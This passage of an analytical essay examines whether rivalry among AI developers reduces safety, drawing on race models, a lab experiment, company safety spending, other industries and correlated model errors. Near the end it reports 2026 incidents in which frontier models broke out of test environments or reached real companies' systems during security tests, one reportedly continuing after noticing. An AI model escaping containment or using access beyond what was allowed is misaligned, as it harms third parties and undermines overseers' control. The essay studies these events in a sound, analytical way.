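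The White House has decided to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a first step that Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't show either country what the other is training. Amodei acknowledges that an agreement would have to deal with the risk of secret cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both governments would have to believe the danger was high and have some way of seeing each other's internal progress. They also mention proposals to enforce cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Such an attack would be a much harsher penalty than a return to racing, but it could start a war.

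Their model also shows a conflict in the American position. In the model, a follower keeps racing until it catches up, and both sides limit their speed together only after that. Amodei wants China to accept limits while export controls keep it behind. China has less reason to accept such limits than ones that let it catch up first, and an American government may be unwilling to offer terms that do.

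## Whether rivalry lowers safety in practice

The race models assume that developers take less care when rivals are close. The best test would follow the same developer with and without close rivals, but nobody has been able to run it. The available evidence comes instead from people playing a simulated race, from what AI companies disclose about their spending, and from industries with a longer record of accidents.

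### A simulated race

#### What one model predicts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each team develops its technology safely or unsafely. A safe team gives up a small amount of payoff and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

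Suppose that the prize, B, matters far more than anything else, and that a safe team needs W rounds to finish. The expected earnings per round are then:

- **Two safe teams:** B/(2W) each.
- **Two unsafe teams:** (1-p)sB/(2W) each, because they finish sooner but may suffer a setback.
- **One of each:** (1-p)sB/W for the unsafe team and nothing for the safe one.

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 - 1/s. But safety spreads only if a team equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival earns more by being safe, which requires p to be above 1 - 1/(3s).

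If unsafe teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those values, every team would prefer a safe race, but all of them end up in an unsafe one. Han and colleagues find that this range widens as more teams join, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the others. When the prize is far off, income from each round matters more and safe strategies do much better.

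#### How people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar race. They recruited 471 people online, paired them, and analysed the choices of the 338 who provided usable data. Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

A Safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players could not know when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

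Unsafe choices also put a winner's earnings at risk. A player who won after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none. The table shows one player's expected earnings under these rules in a nine-round race.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
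|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every version, a player gains a lot from a little recklessness. Against a rival who is always Safe, one Unsafe round turns a tie into a win, and even in the 90% version it carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, a player who copies the rival earns far more than one who stays Safe in the 10% and 60% versions, and slightly more in the 90% version. Two players who are always Safe do much better than two who are always Unsafe in the 60% and 90% versions, but slightly worse in the 10% version.

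From the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and that a player's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results.

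The earlier model does not fit these results well either. Its threshold of 78% lies between 60% and 90%, so it predicts mostly unsafe behaviour in one version and mostly safe in the other. The comparison is loose, though, because the model's teams cannot choose Unsafe just once, and its unsafe teams can suffer a setback even if they lose.

#### The effect of falling behind

The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour much better than the level of risk did. In a simple comparison, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the probability to about 70%.

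Falling behind had a smaller and less consistent effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50% probability to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice in the game. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates these results.

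Even the response to the rival is uncertain. When the analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. They warn that the patterns do not show one choice caused the next. But they cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

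The experiment's main limitation as evidence about rivalry is that every player had exactly one rival, so it cannot show whether people would have acted more safely with no rival or more recklessly with four. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people. Players were individuals with a couple of pounds at stake, while a company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

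If the response to the rival is real, it resembles the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm races because it expects the other to. One developer's carelessness could then make others careless, even if nobody is far behind. Evidence that a rival was being careful might make them more careful, which is one reason to let outsiders inspect developers' work.

### What AI companies spend on safety

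If rivalry lowers safety effort, developers should devote a smaller share of their staff and computing power to safety when their rivals are close. No frontier developer regularly publishes that share, though companies have disclosed isolated figures, usually when announcing a new policy.

#### Computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, spread over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for this work, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

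In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is a large cost, but the figure measures something different from the earlier 20% promise. If a piece of work takes 100 units of computing power and monitoring takes another 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. The figure also doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on safety research, or how much computing power it uses for work that it doesn't monitor.

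According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, and has its strongest models try to escape from the closed environments where it trains new ones. A model must also pass a safety review before each new stage of development. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, which suggests that it is giving up some speed for safety.

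Neither of OpenAI's figures shows whether the 5% share for safety research in Gan's model is realistic. Monitoring may reduce the danger from an AI system already running without helping researchers learn how to make the next one safer.

#### Staff

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved staff from capability work to safety, the clearest recent case of a company doing so. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first few dozen came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. A later group of more than 100 included some senior technical leaders. They moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

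These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many people already worked on safety and how many worked at the company in total. Moving 150 people would raise the safety share by ten percentage points in a technical staff of 1,500, but by only three points in a staff of 5,000. Anthropic could also hire new people to replace them on its capability teams. In his September essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, which could mean 10% or 40%.

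The transfers may not last. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment. Some of the work also has a clear commercial purpose. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and its new restricted computing clusters protect trade secrets as well as model weights. A company might do much of this even if it cared only about keeping its technology from competitors.

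#### Accounts from inside

Employees' accounts give more direct evidence of competitive pressure but don't measure it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarizes a later Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that describes a conflict at both companies between staff worried about risk and managers trying to keep their company competitive.

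David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years and wrote that the company's safety culture was broken. In his view, OpenAI fixes problems mainly after they appear (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He thought the company was moving too fast for him to change this from inside.

Such accounts are valuable because outsiders rarely see how a company makes these decisions. But people who are satisfied with safety have less reason to contact a journalist or write about leaving. A rushed test also doesn't by itself show that rivalry caused the rush, since managers might hurry to meet an investor's deadline or because they think the model is harmless.

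#### Why the figures don't settle the question

A series would need to use the same definition of safety every year. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether to count filters for dangerous requests, protection against hackers, or training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. A company under public pressure could raise its reported share just by choosing a broader definition.

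The share of computing power used for safety and the total amount can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a company triples its computing power while the share for safety falls from 10% to 6%. It now uses 80% more computing power for safety than before, but its other work uses about 16 times as much as safety does, up from nine times. Whether the company has become more careful depends on how quickly the safety problem grows as models improve.

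Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret, because rivalry is only one of many influences on spending. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level at the top of Epoch AI's index, and both increased their safety effort that autumn. Pressures other than close rivalry could explain the increase. OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from the Hugging Face break-in in July, and both companies faced public alarm and possible legislation. Their spending might have risen even more if neither had been worried about losing the lead.

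### When customers want less safety

Other industries have longer records, and vehicle testing provides some of the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety check. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million emissions tests by more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

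Drivers want to pass their emissions tests, and other people breathe most of the pollution. The state capped what testing facilities could charge, so they could not easily compete on price, and some competed by being lenient. Facilities in competitive areas might also test cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues accounted for differences between vehicles. They did not observe cheating directly, but customers tended to leave after a failed test, which makes leniency a convincing explanation.

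The parallel with AI is strongest for the companies that audit developers. An auditor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, particularly if a developer can easily hire another one, so having more auditors could make audits worse. By contrast, most of a developer's ordinary customers want a reliable model. But customers may also prefer a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests or costs less because its maker skipped an expensive test.

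Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a new system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The rules changed in several ways at once, but the result suggests that competition among auditors is much less dangerous when the company under inspection doesn't choose the auditor.

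### Banking: two theories with opposite predictions

Banks also impose some of their risks on other people. If a bank fails, its owners lose at most what they invested, and the deposit insurer and sometimes taxpayers pay for the rest. Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes such failures more likely.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition made American banks less safe. States had once limited competition by restricting new banks and branches. Owners who expected years of high profits had good reason to avoid failure. As the restrictions loosened, those expected profits shrank and taking risks became more attractive. Keeley found that large banks with more market power, judged by their stock market value, held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which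 suggests that depositors considered them safer.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that a bank with little competition can charge borrowers higher interest, which may lead them to take more risk. Suppose a borrower invests 100 in one of two projects. The safe project returns 120, while the risky one returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the borrower repays nothing.

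| Interest rate | Borrower's expected profit from the safe project | Borrower's expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 5 | 7.5 |

The borrower chooses the safe project at the lower interest rate and the risky one at the higher rate, so competition that lowers rates can make banks safer. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added that lower rates give a bank less income from the loans that borrowers repay, which leaves it less money to cover losses on loans that default. In their model, the risk of failure can first fall and then rise as competition increases.

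Keeley's argument applies to AI more directly than the reply does. A company that expects huge profits for many years has a lot to lose from a disaster, so competition that reduces those profits would give it less reason to be careful. But the same profits may also make other companies race harder to win them. Even a very profitable monopolist would take too much risk, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

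Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism has no obvious equivalent in AI, because charging a high price for a model does not usually make the buyer's use of it more dangerous. Their paper still gives a reason not to treat Keeley's result as a general law. Competition can affect the risks customers take as well as those the company takes, and it may raise one while lowering the other.

### Airlines with a strong regulator

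The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 was something like a natural experiment. The government stopped controlling fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. New airlines entered the market, fares fell on many routes and several established carriers failed. Critics feared that struggling airlines would skimp on maintenance.

Airline accident rates nevertheless continued to fall. Aircraft, navigation and training were improving at the same time, so accident rates might have fallen faster without competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found some evidence that financial pressure affects safety. In data on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly if they were small. Any such effect was too small to reverse the industry's progress.

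Airlines have several protections that frontier AI lacks. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, and the public soon hears about it. Investigators independent of both the airline and the FAA find the cause and publish it. The FAA can ground an airline, as it did with the fast-growing low-cost carrier ValuJet in 1996, after a crash killed 110 people. Airlines also operate millions of flights a year, so regulators can learn from small faults long before most of them cause a crash.

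Aircraft manufacturing shows how regulatory oversight can weaken. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee investigation in 2020 blamed both competitive pressure and poor FAA oversight. A regulator that relies heavily on the company it oversees may fail when competitive pressure makes independent oversight most important.

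The airline record supports regulating AI more than leaving competition alone. It suggests that safety can improve while companies compete if a capable regulator sets the minimum standard. But the FAA already had decades of experience when airline competition increased in 1978. An AI regulator would have to learn its job while the technology was changing and companies were racing.

### Accidents without a commercial rival

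Removing competitors does not necessarily remove the pressure to take risks. The Soviet RBMK reactor and NASA's space shuttle both had serious accidents even though neither had a commercial rival at the time.

#### The RBMK reactor

An RBMK reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first put most of the blame on the operators. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The nuclear reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam, and the control rods, meant to stop the reaction, could briefly increase it as they entered the core.

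Engineers had seen the control rod problem in 1983 during tests at Ignalina, another RBMK plant. The designers told other plants about it and planned corrections, but had not made them at Chernobyl before the accident. The operators there did not understand how dangerous the fault was. INSAG-7 also found that the Soviet regulator lacked the independence and authority to enforce safety, and described a poor safety culture throughout the organizations that designed, ran and regulated the reactors.

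A competing manufacturer might have publicized the Soviet reactor's fault, and customers might have bought a different reactor. But Soviet secrecy probably mattered more than the lack of competition, since the necessary information already existed and did not reach people who could act on it. A single AI project that kept its research secret could have the same weakness.

#### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that foam had come off during many earlier flights, and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem because none of those flights had ended in disaster. They kept flying after a significant loss of foam in October 2002. Managers also did not pursue engineers'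 requests for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit.

The board found that schedule pressure had influenced these decisions. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The agency feared losing political support if it missed the deadline, but no company was about to take its customers. The loss of Challenger in 1986 is a less clear example of schedule pressure without commercial rivalry, because the shuttle had competed to launch commercial satellites in the early 1980s. The shuttle had left that market long before Columbia's last flight.

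A national AI project could easily be in a similar position. Its leaders might have promised the president a result by a certain date, or fear that Congress would cut their budget if a test went badly. A foreign rival would add to this pressure. The Soviet nuclear industry and NASA were both part of larger contests for national prestige, so neither shows what an organization would do with no rival at all.

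#### A safer monopoly

Two disasters can't show that monopolies are usually less safe, because these cases were chosen for their accidents. The Columbia board itself described a more successful monopoly, the US Navy's reactor program, which has no commercial competition and had operated for decades without a reactor accident. The Navy engineers' authority does not depend on the people responsible for a ship's schedule, whereas NASA's safety staff relied for money on the programs they were supposed to check. The board recommended giving technical decisions to an independent authority with its own funding.

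This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a board that can stop a national AI project. It also suggests that the board needs its own money and technical staff, since the legal power to stop a project is of little use to a board that depends on the project for information.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | Can buyers judge safety? | Independent safety regulator | What happened |
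|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testing | The public | Partly, but many prefer leniency | The state, with private facilities doing the tests | More rivals, more passes |
| Banking | The deposit insurer, the public and the bank's owners | Only some large depositors try | Yes | Evidence and theory conflict |
| US airlines | Passengers and crew | Mostly after accidents | Yes | Safety kept improving |
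| RBMK reactors | Workers and people nearby | Customers had no choice | No | A known fault was left in place |
| Space shuttle | The crew | NASA was the main user | No | Managers accepted a recurring danger |
| Frontier AI | Users and the public | For common faults, but rarely for catastrophic risk | Limited, and no licensing in the US | Too little data |

Competition does the most damage in these cases when customers benefit from weaker safety and other people suffer the harm. It does less damage when customers are themselves in danger and a regulator can act before they are harmed. Without independent oversight, an organization may take serious risks even if it has no competitors.

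Different dangers from frontier AI resemble different cases. An agent that often deletes files is somewhat like an unsafe airline, because the customer suffers and can switch. A model that helps its user attack someone else is closer to a lenient emissions test. A system that its developer could lose control of is more like the RBMK, since a fault known to a few engineers could harm people who never chose the product. Competition could therefore make everyday AI products more reliable while leaving the worst risks unchanged or increasing them.

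These comparisons are limited because AI models change faster than the products of all the older industries. Reactor designs and aircraft change slowly enough for investigators to study an accident before the next generation arrives, but an AI developer may replace its model several times before an investigation ends. Fast competition could therefore do harm by leaving too little time to learn from accidents, even if every company kept devoting the same share of its resources to safety.

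### Data that would answer the question

The simplest improvement would be to rerun the experiment with players randomly assigned to develop a technology alone, against one rival or against four. Researchers could also let accidents hurt people outside the race, and vary the size of the prize separately from the number of rivals. This would show whether competition itself makes people less careful, though not how much competition affects a large company.

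For real developers, the most useful measure might be how long they test each model. A company usually can't predict exactly when a rival will release a stronger one, so if tests already under way become shorter soon after such a release, while tests at developers without a close rival do not, competition is a likely cause. Researchers would need each company's original schedule, each test's start and end dates, and a record of any tests the company cancelled. They would also need to know how many serious faults each test missed, because a shorter test could be a better one.

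Companies could also report their computing power and staff every quarter, using common definitions. Listing the figures for safety research, monitoring, security and product reliability separately would prevent a rise in one from hiding a fall in another. Five developers would produce only 20 observations a year, and a large accident might affect all five developers at once, so it might take several years of reports to detect a modest effect of rivalry.

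Embedded evaluators could begin collecting these records now. They have a better chance than outsiders of learning why a manager shortened a test or moved researchers to another team, and they could publish totals without revealing a model's design. If companies also shared their schedules from past releases, evaluators might learn whether safety work shrank when a competitor caught up, using records made before anyone knew that researchers would look at them.

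## Whether independent laboratories repeat each other's work and mistakes

Five companies with equal safety budgets could test five different ideas or all test the same one. The benefit of having several developers depends on how much their work differs. It also depends on whether their mistakes differ, because a laboratory is unlikely to catch another's error if it makes the same one.

### When parallel research pays

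Nelson (1959; journal version 1961), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked when the US Air Force should pay for several competing projects instead of choosing one at the start. The case for several projects is strongest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Early work also has to show which projects are weaker, so that the buyer can drop them before the expensive stage. Speed also has to matter, since a buyer with plenty of time could save money by trying one approach after another.

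Suppose a buyer expects any design to cost $100 million to complete, and $3 million of early work reveals a design's true cost. The buyer does this work on several designs and completes the cheapest. The table shows the expected total cost in millions of dollars if costs are normally distributed. Their standard deviation is $20 million in the first and last columns and $5 million in the middle one. In the last column, costs have a correlation of 0.75 between designs.

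| Designs tried | Very uncertain costs | Fairly certain costs | Very uncertain but correlated costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0 | 103.0 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 94.7 | 103.2 | 100.4 |
| 3 | 92.1 | 104.8 | 100.5 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 106.9 | 101.7 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 109.2 | 103.4 |

The buyer should try four designs when costs are very uncertain, but only one when costs are fairly certain, because a second would waste money. If costs are correlated, whatever makes one design expensive tends to make the others expensive too. This halves the gain from comparing designs, so two are enough even when costs are very uncertain.

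Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that it is worth supporting more approaches when success would bring larger benefits and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Research on controlling very capable AI fits both conditions. It fits Nelson's condition about early trials less well because, although testing an idea on a small model is cheap, the result may be a poor guide to whether the idea will work on a much stronger one.

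Competing firms can also duplicate more work than is useful. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which this can happen, although some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success. A firm may profit greatly from making a discovery a month before its rival, while the public benefits only from having it a month sooner. For safety research, too little work may be a more serious problem than too much, since each company can wait for another to find a technique they can all use.

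#### The Manhattan Project's several routes

In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough uranium or plutonium for an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project's leaders paid for several at once. They built reactors to make plutonium and plants to enrich uranium by different processes. They dropped one enrichment method within the year and added another in 1944. By 1945 the enrichment plants were working in sequence, each further enriching the output of the one before. The uranium went into the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the plutonium into the one dropped on Nagasaki.

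Nelson's conditions fit the Manhattan Project well, since the uncertainty was extreme and the leaders feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Different companies ran the plants, but one organization chose the methods, paid for them and could combine the results. A single AI project could likewise pursue several approaches without rivals, but its leaders would have to keep paying for ones they personally doubted. When separate companies pursue different approaches, no one person can cancel them all.

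### Programs that failed together

Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same critical program, run all the versions together and accept the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 tests to enter the experiment, all 27 were run on the same million random cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

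But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes.

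Teams that never communicate can fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each program independently fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one case in 1,000. Two such programs fail together on one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²), compared with one in a million if their failures were unrelated. In general, the chance of a joint failure exceeds the independent rate by the variance across cases in the probability that a program fails.

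Knight and Leveson tested one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not claim that writing several versions was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults. If this also holds for AI safety, laboratories with different offices and tools but the same methods may get little protection from being separate.

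#### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. It used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the initial tests. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which two or more of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

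Using different agent systems did little to prevent identical failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of faulty programs and found that 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. Even the worst groups of three failed only 419 times. Several AI laboratories could likewise protect the world well against one laboratory's unusual mistake, but poorly against a mistake that most of them make.

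### Wrong answers that models share

Nobody has run a similar experiment on the laboratories themselves, but several researchers have compared the errors of their models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% across 71 models, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

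Comparing these figures with random choice exaggerates the models' similarity, because many questions have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others and that people would often choose too. But the models' agreement matters in practice whatever its cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

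Stronger models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges with the formula n/(1 + (n-1)ρ), which gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, for these three. This figure measures how much independent information the three votes contain, not how many judges could replace them.

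Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models hardly changed the correlation on the main test, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation, but the experiment did not identify the cause. Frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker open-weight models. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so diversity is less useful when it comes from adding judges that are often wrong.

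Other evidence is more mixed:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors here, though. If they all give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all miss by 90 points in the same direction.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while another group of models had an average correlation of 0.90. Two leading developers can therefore produce models with quite different weaknesses, at least on some tasks.

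Errors that models share would affect safety most directly where developers use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A developer that monitored its agents with a competitor's model might therefore catch more errors than it would with its own, but fewer than if the two models erred independently.

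Model errors are much weaker evidence about the laboratories' research, because a company's safety team can disagree with its own model and human researchers choose most of the experiments. If the laboratories' attempts at the safety problem were as correlated as the three frontier judges' errors, the 83% chance of at least one success in the earlier example would fall to about 53%. Nobody knows whether the true correlation is higher or lower, but it may rise as developers let their models do more of the research.

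### One contractor and four developers

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of the cases involved Irregular, a contractor that tests frontier models for security risks, so the four laboratories' failures were less separate than they first appeared.

| Developer | Cause | Public disclosure |
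|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Agents broke out of an isolated test environment | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's environment had unintended internet access | 30 July |
| Meta | The same fault at Irregular | 5 August |
| OpenAI (other incidents) | The same fault at Irregular | By 7 August |
| Google | The same fault at Irregular | 18 September |

The Hugging Face break-in had a separate cause. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that OpenAI's agent got out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas configuration errors had put Meta's and Anthropic's models online. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' shared incident to a single test in which a model had to attack an invented company. The invented name matched a real domain name that Irregular had overlooked. The models believed they were in a simulation,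 and a few targeted the real company.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents share one faulty test environment, they are mainly evidence about its supplier. They would be strong evidence about how hard frontier models are to contain if four laboratories had independently lost control of four models. The four companies competed and trained their models separately, but all relied on the precautions of the same contractor, Irregular. A single national project that hired Irregular would have faced the same risk.

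The models did not all behave the same way. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped before completing the action in all three of its cases, while Claude reportedly continued after recognizing that it had reached real companies. This suggests differences between developers can limit the damage from a shared fault. The comparison is rough, though, because the models faced different situations and each company described its own cases.

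#### How one disclosure exposed the others

Having several developers helped to uncover the fault. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs, and it found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. Irregular disabled the test after working on the problem with a customer, and told the other affected developers in late July. In less than two weeks, OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery of a fault affecting four companies.

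The fault was hard to find because such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a long run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner.

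The public learned about the fault more slowly than the developers did. Google had known since late July but judged that it did not need to disclose its cases, because Gemini had stopped. In early August, Irregular would not say whether other customers were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. The delay probably did little to stop other developers from protecting themselves, since Anthropic had already described the problem. But until September, outsiders could not tell how widespread the problem was or compare Gemini's conduct with Claude's. They might also have mistaken Google's silence for evidence that its tests were safer.

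Irregular now wants clearer ways for organizations to share information, including rules agreed in advance for exchanging transcripts. Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* reports that Demis Hassabis has backed calls for developers to share data and agree on standards for reporting such incidents.

### What the laboratories share

#### Published research

The major laboratories publish a good deal of safety research, much of it on the same subjects. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches. They also listed approaches that researchers elsewhere were exploring but none of the three companies had published on. The companies might therefore concentrate on the same areas and neglect others, although a count of papers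 misses unpublished work.

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how it can be useful for several laboratories to pursue the same idea. These tools break down the activity inside a model into features that people can often interpret. Anthropic reported promising results in 2023, and by the summer of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained large sparse autoencoders on language models. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that simpler methods had worked better at detecting harmful requests, and gave the approach lower priority. All three companies had spent money on the same idea, but Anthropic and OpenAI could use Google DeepMind's results when deciding whether to continue.

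#### The Frontier Model Forum

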